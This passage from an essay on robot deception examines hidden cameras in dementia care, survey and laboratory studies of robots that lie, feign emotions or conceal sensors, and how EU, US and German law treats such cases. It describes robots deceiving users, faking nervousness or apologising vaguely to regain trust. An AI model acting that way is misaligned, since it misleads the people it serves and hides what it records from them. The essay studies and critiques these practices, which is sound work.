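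Keeping quiet about the hidden camera differs from a therapeutic lie because it lets the camera go on filming the person every day. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* describes a hierarchy by Dresser that runs from distraction and redirection to outright lies, which are justified only as a last resort to protect the patient. It also mentions a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her that he was going shopping, which reassured her until he came back.

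Dresser's hierarchy can therefore make hiding a property seem less serious than it is. The robot's answer that it helps around the house is true and gentle, but it may hide the camera from the woman as effectively as a lie would. Medical ethicists disagree about a similar question. Abram Brummett and Erica Salter think that clinicians need a stronger justification for lying to a patient than for leaving something out, but *Justifying Clinical Deception* criticises this conclusion.

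### Who judges the benefit

One objection to all these justifications is that the deceiver decides whether the deception is beneficial. The daughter decides that hiding the camera is good for her mother, but she also worries less herself if it stays on. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* finds that carers commonly make such decisions for people with dementia rather than with them.

Brummett and Salter, discussing the equivalent problem in medicine, put the burden of proof on the deceiver. *When, if ever, and under which circumstances, is deception performed* contains guidance on emotional machines that would require the designer to justify any deception and an external authority to certify the justification. That could stop a company from selling a robot with a pointless deception built in. But a regulator who certifies the robot can't know whether this particular woman is frightened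 of cameras.

The right decision may also change as her illness progresses. Cox and colleagues note that carers usually try to keep people in the early stages of dementia in touch with reality, but that doing so later can cause distress. They ask how a robot could judge someone's cognitive abilities well enough to know when deception is appropriate. It would be safer not to leave this to the robot. Someone independent of the family and the supplier could review the woman's case every few months and ask her what she thinks of being watched.

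### When care and business mix

Something that benefits a patient often benefits someone else too. Cox and colleagues point out that some deception in care results from a lack of resources. They cite a study of Norwegian nursing homes by Christine Øye and Frode Jacobsen, who found that staff sometimes put residents in chairs too deep and low for them to get out of alone. This kept residents from wandering off and hurting themselves, but a home with enough staff might not have needed to. A hidden camera could similarly protect residents while letting a care home employ fewer people at night.

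Mixed motives don't cancel a benefit, as a supplier could point out, since surgeons help their patients and also get paid. But a surgeon's patient knows about the payment and has agreed to the operation. Bridewell and Isaac's idea of ranked goals suggests judging which motive matters more by what happens when they conflict. If the woman stops minding the camera, the supplier no longer has a reason to keep the light off for her sake. If it still keeps the light off because people who don't know about the camera provide better data, sparing her distress was never its main reason.

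Even a well-meant deception can affect people it wasn't meant for. In *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018), Arkin asks how anyone could ensure that robots use deception only in the context their developers intended. The disabled light, for example, also hides the camera from the woman's visiting grandchildren, who are neither ill nor frightened.

### Discovery and honest alternatives

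If the woman finds the lens or hears a nurse mention a recording, she may distrust the robot, and she may feel betrayed if she regards it as a friend. Rosalind Abdool treats the risk of significant distrust as a constraint on when clinicians may deceive patients.

Even if her mother would soon forget the discovery, as the daughter could reply, she might remain uneasy without remembering why, and her friends would remember and might start to doubt their own robots. A better reply is to make the practice public. A care service could tell all its clients, before they become ill, when it may stop reminding patients about monitoring and who has to approve this. Clients could refuse in advance, and anyone who later discovered a case would already know the rule that allowed it. This is also a sensible way to interpret Matthias's requirement that deception be transparent.

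An honest approach can often provide the same benefit, too. Abdool accepts deception only when no plausible alternative would do better. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* similarly allows only "minimally-necessary deception", meaning no more than the patient's wellbeing requires. The woman might accept an alarm pendant or a pressure mat beside her bed. She might also be less frightened if her daughter said "it calls me if you fall" instead of explaining the camera.

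These alternatives may fail. She may leave the pendant on a shelf, and a mat beside the bed won't detect a fall in the bathroom. Hiding the camera is then easier to justify, provided she hasn't made an informed refusal. But her daughter should try the alternatives first, because a family usually has weeks to try out a pendant, while Isaac's robot has only a moment to answer the murderer.

The same principle applies to false displays. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* suggests that a robot could turn its head away while helping someone undress, to protect the person's comfort, privacy and dignity. If a camera in the robot's chest keeps recording, this is the same as the case of the averted eyes, but with a kinder motive. The designers could make the gesture honest by having the robot stop recording whenever it turns its head away. If the robot still needs a camera to find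 the buttons, it could say so and delete the images immediately.

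## How people judge and react to deceptive robots

Arguments about deceptive robots often depend on assumptions about what people expect and resent. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions by asking people to judge written stories, and others by having robots deceive people in a laboratory.

### Three stories

Rosero and colleagues recruited people online and gave each person one of three stories, one for each of Danaher's kinds of deception. Their final sample was 498 people with an average age of 37. Two of the stories are the cleaning robot in the holiday house and the sore co-worker. In the third, a care robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Her husband has been dead for about three years, but when she asks when he will be home, the robot tells her it will be soon.

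Participants first rated their approval of the robot's behaviour from -100 to 100. They then said whether the behaviour was deceptive and rated how deceptive it was from 0 to 100.

| Story | Mean approval | Mean deceptiveness | "Yes, deceptive" | "No" | "Not sure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie about Maria's husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 | 38 | 38 |
| Feigned soreness | -39.3 | 60.4 | 92 | 36 | 38 |
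| Hidden recording | -74.6 | 78.3 | 117 | 12 | 32 |

The counts add up to 496, two short of the full sample, but this doesn't change the pattern. People rated the lie and the feigned soreness as about equally deceptive, yet on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the feigned soreness. So they weren't simply using "deceptive" to mean "wrong". The story accounted for 35% of the variation in approval but only 6% of the variation in deceptiveness.

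Disapproval may still have influenced what people called deceptive. The care robot tells Maria something it knows to be false, which is deception on almost any definition, but 76 of 169 people answered "no" or "not sure". Far fewer gave those answers about the cleaning robot, which says nothing. People may be reluctant to use a critical word for a kind act, especially just after giving it a good approval rating. Some also think a robot can't deceive anyone. Fourteen of those who read about Maria mentioned the robot's programming or its inability to deceive.

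Rosero and colleagues had predicted that more people would be unsure about the feigned soreness, because philosophers disagree about whether such displays are deceptive, but the number of "not sure" answers did not differ significantly. They suggest that the issue may divide the public less than it divides researchers. But people can disagree without being unsure, and 92 said "yes" while 36 said "no". The story also states that the robot is unable to have feelings, the point Danaher and Turkle would argue about. Someone who accepts ethical behaviourism could read the story and still call the remark deceptive.

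### Justifications and blame

Participants also had to say how they would justify what the robot did. Of the 98 who gave a common justification for lying to Maria, 64 cited preventing harm and 34 cited her feelings. Only 10 said nothing could justify it. For the feigned soreness, 45 gave a common justification, almost always that the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues, and 38 said nothing could justify it.

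The hidden recording was the only case in which more people rejected any justification (58) than gave a common one (38), even though the question invited them to find one and the story mentioned a possible reason, a string of robberies in the area. Of those 38 people, 23 cited the robberies or safety, and 15 thought the video might be for checking the robot's work. Some of the paper's percentages don't match its counts (it gives 15 out of 38 as 28.6%), so the counts are safer to use.

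When the researchers asked whether anyone else had been deceptive, 111 of the 161 people who read about the recording named the owner or manager of the house. Sixteen named the robot's programmer or creator, and 32 named nobody. These counts don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that people see this deception as "stemming more from the designers than the robot itself". More people blamed a programmer for the lie to Maria (36) and for the feigned soreness (21) than for the recording.

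Blaming the owner is reasonable because the story never mentions a manufacturer. If it had said that the manufacturer was secretly collecting the video, readers would probably have blamed the manufacturer too, so the result doesn't show that the public would excuse companies. It is also hard to explain why seventeen people thought that Anita, the worker who stops the robot out of concern, or her colleagues were being deceptive. Some of them may have misread the question.

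### What the stories can't separate

The study used only one story for each kind of deception, and the stories differ in many other ways. The lie is meant to spare Maria pain. The feigned soreness leaves another worker carrying a couch. The recording invades the privacy of a guest who couldn't cancel the booking. People may have been objecting to secret filming rather than to hidden properties in general. The ranking might reverse if, for instance, one robot hid its ability to sing and another falsely claimed that it could detect smoke. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend writing several stories for each kind.

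The recording story also tests how people judge silence, not a misleading cue. Rosero and colleagues count it as a case of dishonest anthropomorphism because they consider the robot's role as a housekeeper humanlike, but the robot does nothing to suggest that it isn't filming. The ratings therefore don't show whether people would judge averted eyes more or less harshly. A better experiment would keep the house, the camera and the owner the same, and vary only whether the robot says nothing, turns its eyes away, or answers "no" when the guest asks if it is recording. That would show whether ordinary people care, as Mahon does, about the difference between keeping someone ignorant and giving them a false belief.

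The participants read about the robot in a story rather than encountering it as guests. Rosero and colleagues compare their result with a real case that MIT Technology Review reported in 2022. Test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner had taken pictures inside people's homes, including of children and of someone on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images as training data, and some of the images ended up in social media groups. According to iRobot, the people in them had agreed to the collection. The angry reaction suggests that people also object to such recording in real life, though they were reacting to the leak as well.

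### Deception that is meant to help

In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues asked Americans when a person or a robot may deceive a learner for the learner's own good. They ran three online surveys in early 2023, with 86, 82 and 78 usable responses. The deceiver was a human in the first survey and a robot in the other two. The third survey also included videos for every scenario except the swimming lesson.

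The table shows how many of the answers accepted deception. Each participant answered several questions about each scenario.

| Scenario | Human deceiver | Robot, text only | Robot, with videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False encouragement for an older adult learning to sort pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Falsely promising to catch a child who jumps into a pool | 29% | 18% | 33% (no video) |
| Letting an older adult win at Connect 4 | 62% | 60% | 52% |
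| Letting a child win at Connect 4 | 71% | 51% | 51% |

In most answers, participants opposed deception where a mistake could injure or kill someone, and they often gave this risk as their reason. In the board game, those who accepted deception mentioned fun and low stakes, while some who opposed it found it patronising to let a 70-year-old win. Hardly anyone mentioned whether the older adult sorting pills was frustrated or calm.

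Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge deception by a robot much as they judge deception by a human. This conclusion fits the game with an older adult better than the game with a child, where acceptance was 20 percentage points lower for the robot than for the human. They also warn against comparing the scenarios directly, because the word "game" alone might have made people more lenient. Some of their tests count answers as if each came from a different person, which makes the majorities look more certain than they are.

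A robot that disguises deliberately bad moves in the board game as mistakes is hiding one of its own properties, how well it can play. (Some of the questions were instead about letting the other player cheat.) About half of the answers accepted the robot's behavior, whereas readers of the cleaning robot story overwhelmingly condemned the hidden recording. The studies used different questions and samples, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people care more about what a robot hides and whom this harms than about whether it hides something.

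### Robots that deceive people in the laboratory

Esposito, Rossi and Rossi's systematic review covers studies in which a robot deceives the participants themselves. They found 439 records in two scientific databases in early 2024 and included 16 studies, published between 2010 and 2023. Each study had to describe the robot's behaviour as deceptive, and the deception had to be programmed on purpose. The studies had 2,663 participants, but 1,565 of them were in one study, and several others had fewer than 25. The measures varied so much that Esposito and colleagues didn't try to combine the results statistically.

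Here are some of the experiments they describe.

| What the robot did | Participants | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moved slowly, then suddenly much faster | 20 | People felt outwitted |
| Said it was excited to work with someone, or claimed to share their exercise preferences | 92 and 121 | People did more exercise and rated the robot as more trustworthy than one that made no such remarks |
| Blamed a person for its own mistake | 14 | People entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game and found it less kind |
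| Gave wrong suggestions in a memory game | 37 | Trust was lower |
| Moved towards one target while aiming for another | 60 | People found it more entertaining and intelligent but trusted it less |
| Secretly evened out wins between players | 24 | Trust fell when this followed honest play, and rose when honest play followed it |

The reviewers classify 12 of the 16 studies as involving a false impression of the robot's own state. Three of these are about which target a robot is moving towards, and most of the rest are about displays of emotion or preference. Only the robot that suddenly sped up was hiding an ability. None of the studies tested a hidden sensor or a concealed remote operator, and Esposito and colleagues note that researchers have neglected omission and concealment. We therefore know least from laboratory experiments about the type of deception that readers in Rosero and colleagues'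 study condemned most.

Researchers already use concealed operators, so they could also study them. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), for example, a person controlled a small humanoid by the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden operator makes a robot appear to act by itself. Researchers could tell participants about the operator afterwards and measure how their trust changes.

The exercise experiment, by Katie Winkle and colleagues, is the most useful for judging false displays. The robot claimed feelings or preferences it didn't have, and trust went up. But most participants thought either that the robot wasn't deceptive, often because it was obviously a machine, or that its deception was acceptable. When people compared several versions of the robot, the vast majority said none was deceptive. These reactions are much milder than the average disapproval of the sore co-worker.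 One likely reason is that the exercise robot's remarks encouraged people to do something good for them, while the co-worker's complaint left somebody else to carry a heavy couch.

Cruz and colleagues report that most earlier studies found that trust falls when people notice a deception, and that it fell even when a robot merely suggested that it could lie. In the experiment with the secretly balanced wins, however, learning about the lies didn't make people less willing to play again.

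It isn't always clear that deception caused a fall in trust, as with the ice cream robot, which people enjoyed but trusted less. A robot that gives wrong suggestions in a memory game also looks incompetent, which could itself lower trust. In a rock-paper-scissors experiment with 73 students, the robot sometimes cheated by changing its gesture after seeing the student's, and sometimes by announcing the wrong result. Students tended to regard the changed gesture as cheating and the wrong announcement as a malfunction. A robot that falsely says it has no camera might also seem faulty rather than dishonest.

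Some questionnaires separate trust in a robot's performance from trust in its morals. In the experiment with the small humanoid, moral trust fell significantly after the robot broke participants' trust, while performance trust did not. This is weak evidence, because technical problems forced the researchers to discard data from 10 of their 24 participants.

### Apologies after a lie

In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Kantwon Rogers and colleagues studied what a robot can do once people discover that it has lied. Participants drove in a simulation with a robot assistant that lied about police on the road. Twenty took part in person and 341 online, and 45% and 31% of them respectively followed its advice about their speed. After they found out about the lie, the robot responded in one of five ways:

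- it gave no apology,
- it said sorry without admitting that it had deceived them,
- it apologised and admitted the deception,
- it gave an emotional apology,
- it explained why it had lied.

Trust fell whichever response people received. In the online experiment, how far it fell depended on the response, but accounts of this result conflict. Esposito and colleagues write that the apology without an admission left trust lower than the other responses did. Rogers and colleagues, who ran the experiment, concluded that this apology best limited the loss of trust. The disagreement may come from the wording of the result, since a "lower" change in trust can mean a smaller loss.

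If Rogers and colleagues are right, a vague "sorry" may work because people assume that the robot made a mistake, as the students did when it announced the wrong result. The apology would then restore trust by leaving them with a false belief about why the robot misled them. The emotional apology has a similar problem, because a robot without emotions falsely displays one to be forgiven. In the review's largest study, people also blamed a robot less when it justified its actions by citing its mental states, such as what it "wanted". These findings are worrying because a company could use one deception to repair the damage from another.

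Research on other breaches of trust suggests that such repairs have limits. In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), no strategy fully restored people's view of a robot's ability or integrity after three violations, and denials worked worst. A humanlike robot that offered apologies, denials or promises also seemed to have less integrity than a machine-like one that did the same. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites evidence that an apology can help when people attribute a failure to incompetence, so a dishonest robot may benefit from seeming incompetent.

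More recent work with robots still focuses on failures. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) examines how levels of failure awareness affect trust when people and robots work together. It also cites a finding that a robot that promises to do better and then fails again loses more trust than one that says nothing. A manufacturer that promised to stop recording and didn't might likewise lose more trust than one that made no promise. But a broken promise about a camera is also a breach of privacy, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

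### Robots that give themselves away

In *RoboLeaks* (2025), Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose making robots show signs of nervousness when they deceive people. They call this "leakage", after the idea that human liars reveal themselves involuntarily. They hope leakage would make robots more humanlike and more transparent, so that people lose less trust in them.

Researchers have designed an experiment but not reported any results. A student would try to guess a hidden colour code in the game Mastermind while a Furhat robot, which has a projected face, gave feedback. In one condition the feedback would be accurate. In another the robot would calmly praise the student even for bad guesses. In the third it would give the same false praise but act nervous, widening its eyes, blinking 50% more often, raising its pitch on some words and pausing for up to half a second. The researchers predict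 that students would trust the nervous robot more than the calm deceptive one, but less than the honest one.

There are reasons to doubt this. In an online study, *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues found that people trusted a robot less when its words didn't match its non-verbal behaviour. The nervous robot would create such a mismatch. The signs may also be hard to read. *RoboLeaks* itself describes research on human lying as inconsistent, and cites a finding that only higher pitch and wider pupils were particularly reliable cues. Students who missed the signs would still be deceived, while those who understood them would know the praise was false and might no longer be encouraged by it.

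The proposal also replaces one false impression with another, because the robot would reveal that its praise is false by appearing nervous, which it isn't. If people learned to look for signs of nervousness, they would be more likely to believe a robot that lied without showing them, and its designers would decide when it showed them. A robot that said "I praise everyone, to keep them going" would be more transparent, and people wouldn't have to watch for signs such as blinking.

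### What approval ratings can contribute

Approval ratings are most useful for finding out which norms people hold. Danaher's definition of deception depends on the norms that people associate with a signal, and philosophers can easily mistake their own expectations for everyone's. If most people had approved of the cleaning robot, it would have been harder to argue that the host had broken an established norm by staying silent. Participants' strong disapproval supports that argument, although Rosero and colleagues asked them only to judge the recording and did not ask whether they would have expected someone to mention it.

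The reasons people give can be more informative than their ratings. People who defended the recording because of the robberies assumed that the video was for security. One can then ask whether it was, and whether a visible camera would have worked as well. The reasons people gave for opposing false encouragement in pill sorting also depend on whether it leads to more mistakes, which researchers could check.

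But a rating can't show that a deception is permissible. The people who approved of lying to Maria weren't in her position, and she had no say. The average also hides deep disagreement. Approval of that lie had a standard deviation of 59 points. Even if 95% of people had approved of secretly filming guests, a guest who objected would still have lost their privacy without agreeing to it.

Ratings also vary with the question. Esposito and colleagues report that participants in Shim and Arkin's experiment on false praise found it hard to judge general statements about robot deception, and were slightly more accepting when a statement named a setting such as medicine or rescue. A company seeking public support for a deceptive robot could therefore ask people about a sympathetic example, such as Maria, and cite the result to defend something quite different.

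Measures of trust have another weakness as a guide to ethics, because trust falls mainly when people discover a deception. A robot that hid its camera perfectly would still score well on trust questionnaires, so designers who aim only to keep trust high have a reason to hide things better. When people find the camera and stop trusting the robot, they are responding correctly to what they have learned. The harm lies in the recording and in the trust they placed in the robot before.

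It is more relevant to ask the people a robot might deceive what they believe about it. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* treats how such people experience and interpret robots as evidence of whether deception is occurring. Researchers could ask a guest what the cleaning robot can sense, or a care home resident whether the robot seal likes her, and compare the answers with what is known. That would identify false beliefs that an approval rating can't detect, including those of people who are happy with their robot.

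## What laws and standards already require

Most of the laws that apply to misleading robots were written to regulate other things, such as chatbots, advertisements and bugging devices, so they cover some properties of a robot much better than others. Several require companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but few of these mention what the machine records or who is steering it.

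### The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The duty applies whether a provider forgot the notice or left it out to mislead people, though authorities can consider intent when they set a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

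The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the rule. They make clear that the rule covers robots, since they say interaction can be physical and give humanoid robots and robotic companion pets as examples. They exclude industrial robots in closed settings and systems that only collect data passively. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

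Each person must get the notice no later than their first interaction with the robot, so telling the owner isn't enough if the robot also interacts with visitors. A line in the manual doesn't count, and neither does a musical tone by itself. One clear notice is usually enough, but the European Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier contexts, such as when users are children or elderly, or may become attached to an AI companion. The system must also identify itself when someone asks or seems confused about what it is.

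The Act makes no exception for people who find the notice upsetting. If a robot seal counts as an AI system, its maker must include the notice even if residents with dementia are happier thinking the seal is alive.

The notice only has to convey the "artificial, non-human nature" of whatever the person is dealing with. It doesn't have to mention a camera, a remote operator or the absence of feelings. Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, should also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. This answers part of Danaher's Cyrano question. But a home robot could truthfully tell a shop that it was acting for its owner while sending recordings of the owner to its manufacturer.

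Article 50(3) comes closer to dealing with hidden properties. It applies to systems that use biometric data, such as images of people's faces, to infer their emotions or intentions or to sort them into categories such as age groups. Anyone who uses such a system professionally must inform the people exposed to it. A family with a mood-reading robot has no such duty to its guests, but a host who regularly earns money from a holiday house probably does. The article doesn't cover ordinary cameras, so it would require the host to tell a guest that the cleaning robot was guessing their mood, but not that it was filming them.

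### When the robot's nature is obvious

Providers don't need to give the Article 50(1) notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly and says there should be almost no doubt. Visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that a robot is a machine, while close imitation of a living thing makes it less obvious. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't qualify for the exception.

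Sony would therefore have had a better case for omitting the notice with AIBO, which had a plastic body, than the maker of a fur-covered robot seal. But under the guidelines, providers also can't rely on the exception if the public can use the system and its nature would be less obvious to vulnerable people, such as children or people with cognitive disabilities. Taken literally, this could deny the exception to most companion robots. Yet the guidelines treat AI built into home appliances as obvious if it only helps people use the appliance. A robot vacuum that takes cleaning commands probably qualifies, but it may not if it also chats about its owner's day.

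The exception makes sense if the only aim is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but it does not help someone who can already see that and wants to know whether the robot is filming.

A recent amendment has caused some confusion about dates. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it postponed the obligations for many "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The amendment also gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. But AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator, notes that this second delay doesn't apply to systems that interact directly with people. The duty to give notice has therefore applied to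 robots since August 2026, including models already on sale.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain kinds of manipulation outright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
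2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies to providers and professional users of the system, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

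The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully" in its text. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and that legislators widened it to include systems that merely have this effect. The European Commission adds that a system may learn manipulative or deceptive techniques in training without any human wanting it to. The ban could therefore cover a companion robot that learned to say it missed its owner because this prolonged their conversations, if the harm was serious enough.

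The ban can also apply when people know what is happening but can't resist it. If a robot whimpers when its owner tries to cancel a subscription, the manufacturer couldn't defend itself just by showing that the owner knew the whimpering was scripted. This is consistent with Cohen's view that manipulation needn't be deceptive.

The averted eyes fit the second condition well. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people don't notice another. The condition of significant harm is harder to meet, because the guidelines mainly discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. An invasion of privacy would probably have to cause serious distress or financial loss to qualify.

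Pepper's false promises to set medication reminders are also a difficult case. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system that incidentally hallucinates might not count as using deceptive techniques, especially if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. An app for elderly care could hardly meet the last condition. But the guidelines also say the ban should be read narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, and a court might not regard an accidental falsehood as a "technique".

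### Misleading consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law from long before social robots, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement. There must be

- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead,
- a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
- a material effect, meaning that the practice is likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it.

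If a company targets a group such as children or the elderly, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. This test isn't limited to particular products, so it covers robots.

The FTC doesn't have to show that a seller intended to deceive or that anyone was actually misled. Evidence of intent still helps it prove the required elements. For example, it presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that ordinary consumers would need the information. US consumer law therefore matches the Sharkeys' view that deception doesn't require intent, not Sorell and Draper's view that it does.

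A seller's silence is deceptive only if it leaves a misleading impression uncorrected. The FTC recognises that a product's "nature, appearance, or intended use" can create such an impression without any words, and a robot's humanlike cues could do so too. But the FTC may need evidence of what consumers assume. In 1976 it dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods on sale in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers thought Alaska Natives had made them by hand. A complaint about a robot's inconspicuous camera lens could fail for the same reason if nobody showed that consumers assumed the robot had no camera.

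According to the FTC, a seller that makes first contact through a deceptive practice may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. For example, if an advertisement falsely suggests that a robot works alone, the company may have broken the law even if its order page mentions remote operators.

The closest precedent for a secretly steered robot may be a 1965 US Supreme Court ruling on a shaving cream commercial. The commercial appeared to show the cream softening sandpaper enough for a razor to shave it clean, but the "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered with sand. The Court agreed with the FTC that this was deceptive, because viewers thought they were seeing proof with their own eyes. The same reasoning could apply to a commercial that claims to prove a robot is autonomous while somebody steers it off camera.

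The FTC generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. It rejected this defence for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase, alongside the seller's other grossly exaggerated claims, would make consumers more likely to believe that the antenna was better than others. A company that advertised a robot dog's "real emotions" to children would have difficulty arguing that this was an obvious exaggeration.

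EU consumer law also prohibits misleading actions and omissions about a product's main characteristics. The European Commission notes that sellers' duties to inform consumers apply even when it is obvious that the product uses AI. Sellers can also break the rules by paltering, which means presenting accurate information in a way that misleads people.

Consumer law protects people who buy or pay for something. The guest who pays for the holiday house can complain about the host's omission, but a child who meets a companion robot at her grandmother's home has bought nothing, so consumer law doesn't protect her. EU data protection law covers more people, because it generally requires organisations that collect personal data to tell those people that they are doing so and why, whatever the organisation's motives. It exempts purely personal or household activities, so the grandmother may have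 no duty to inform the child, but the manufacturer does if it keeps the video for its own purposes.

### Germany's ban on disguised recorders

German law has a rule aimed at hidden cameras and microphones. According to Schwenke (2017), legislators introduced it in 1986 to deal with "mini-spies", espionage equipment disguised as everyday objects. In February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, applied it to My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected doll that listened to children's questions through a concealed microphone and answered them.

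The Bundesnetzagentur (2017) explained that the ban covers objects that imitate other objects or are disguised as everyday things, and are particularly suitable for secretly recording people's private speech or images. The agency was concerned that the doll Cayla could transmit conversations without the parents' knowledge and that a company could use it to advertise to the family. If the manufacturer hadn't secured the Bluetooth connection, anyone nearby could also listen in. The agency was describing risks and did not allege that anyone had used the doll in these ways.

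The ban covers possession as well as manufacture, sale and import. Fortune (2017) cited a CNN report in which a spokesman for the regulator said that owning the doll was illegal and that people should destroy its "functionality". But the regulator planned no proceedings against parents and didn't ask shops who had bought the doll. In November it also banned the sale of children's watches with a covert listening function. It had found that some parents were using them to eavesdrop on teachers during lessons (Bundesnetzagentur, 2017).

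The rule is now section 8 of a law called the TDDDG. In the unofficial translation in DATUREX's *Misuse of Telecommunications Installations*, it covers only devices that are both "particularly suitable for and intended for" secret recording. Purpose therefore matters more than under the FTC's test. But the section also defines when a device counts as intended for secret recording, so the maker's stated purpose may not decide whether the rule applies.

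Unlike consumer law, the ban protects anyone the device might record. Its weakness is that it was designed for things that don't look like recorders, such as a doll that transmits conversations. A robot vacuum with a visible lens isn't obviously disguised, and its camera may be there to help it avoid obstacles. Schwenke used the Cayla case to ask whether a ban from the 1980s was still suitable when so many household products contain microphones.

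### Laws on AI companions

New York's law on AI companions has applied since November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship, for instance by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Operators, meaning the companies that provide them, must tell users at the start of an interaction that they aren't communicating with a human, and repeat this at least every three hours if the interaction continues. (They don't have to give the opening notice more than once a day.)

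California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If they know the user is a minor, they must always disclose that it is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours.

Both laws can cover more than software on a screen. California exempts stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant, but only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A talking companion robot or toy that does either can therefore fall under the law. A robot seal that only squeaks probably doesn't, because California's definition requires the system to use natural language. China's internet regulator published draft measures on humanlike AI services in December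 2025. They cover services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with people, through sound as well as text, which would include a talking robot. The draft requires providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI.

The duties in all these laws apply whether or not anyone intends to mislead. They are meant to stop people from mistaking a machine for a person, so they do little to help people who mistake a remotely operated robot for an autonomous one. They could even make matters worse. If a companion robot automatically announced every three hours that the user wasn't communicating with a human, the announcement would be false whenever an operator was speaking through it. It would sound official, and it would wrongly reassure someone like Jonathan, who wanted to confide in a machine because it wouldn't criticise him, that no one was listening.

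### Voluntary principles and standards

The British principles for robotics came out of a 2010 workshop that the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council helped to organise. The fourth principle states that robots are manufactured artefacts, that designers shouldn't make them deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that their machine nature should be transparent. It clearly covers physical robots, but a deceptive display that exploits nobody may comply. The transparency requirement concerns the robot's being a machine and doesn't mention sensors or operators, although under the fifth principle people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

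IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from an international association of engineers, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5, with separate scales for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. At the higher levels for users, a robot can explain why it has just done something. Separate scales are useful because a robot can be very open with its owner and tell a visitor nothing. The standard measures what people can find out, regardless of what designers intended. It doesn't specify how transparent a particular robot should be. A care home could require a certain level in the robots it buys, but a manufacturer with no such customers can choose a low one.

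BS 8611 is a British guide to the ethical design of robots, and its current edition dates from 2023. It recommends that designers identify ethical hazards and reduce the risks, much as they would with sharp edges or hot surfaces. The first edition, from 2016, counted both intentional and unintentional deception as hazards, along with anthropomorphism. Designers who follow this approach have to look for false impressions before selling the robot, even if they never meant to mislead anyone. However, the guide's recommendations aren't binding.

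### The four cases under the law

The table applies the binding rules to the four cases. Each column assumes that the events took place where that rule applies. The table leaves out the companion laws because none of the four robots has a sustained relationship with anyone.

| Case | AI Act notice | AI Act ban on manipulation | FTC deception test | German ban on disguised recorders | EU data protection law |
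| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot with averted eyes | Doesn't cover the camera | Caught only if significant harm is likely | Probably caught, if a company sells it to consumers | Caught, if the device is intended for secret recording | Caught, if a company or other organisation keeps the video |
| Cleaning robot in the holiday house | Doesn't cover the camera | Probably not caught | Possibly caught, as an omission by the host | Depends on how well the camera is hidden and what it is for | Caught, because the host must inform the guest |
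| Sore co-worker | Doesn't cover the false soreness | Probably not caught | Probably not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Remotely controlled robot | Doesn't cover the operator | Caught only if significant harm is likely | Caught, if the false impression helps to sell the robot | Probably not caught | Caught, if the company records people through it without telling them |

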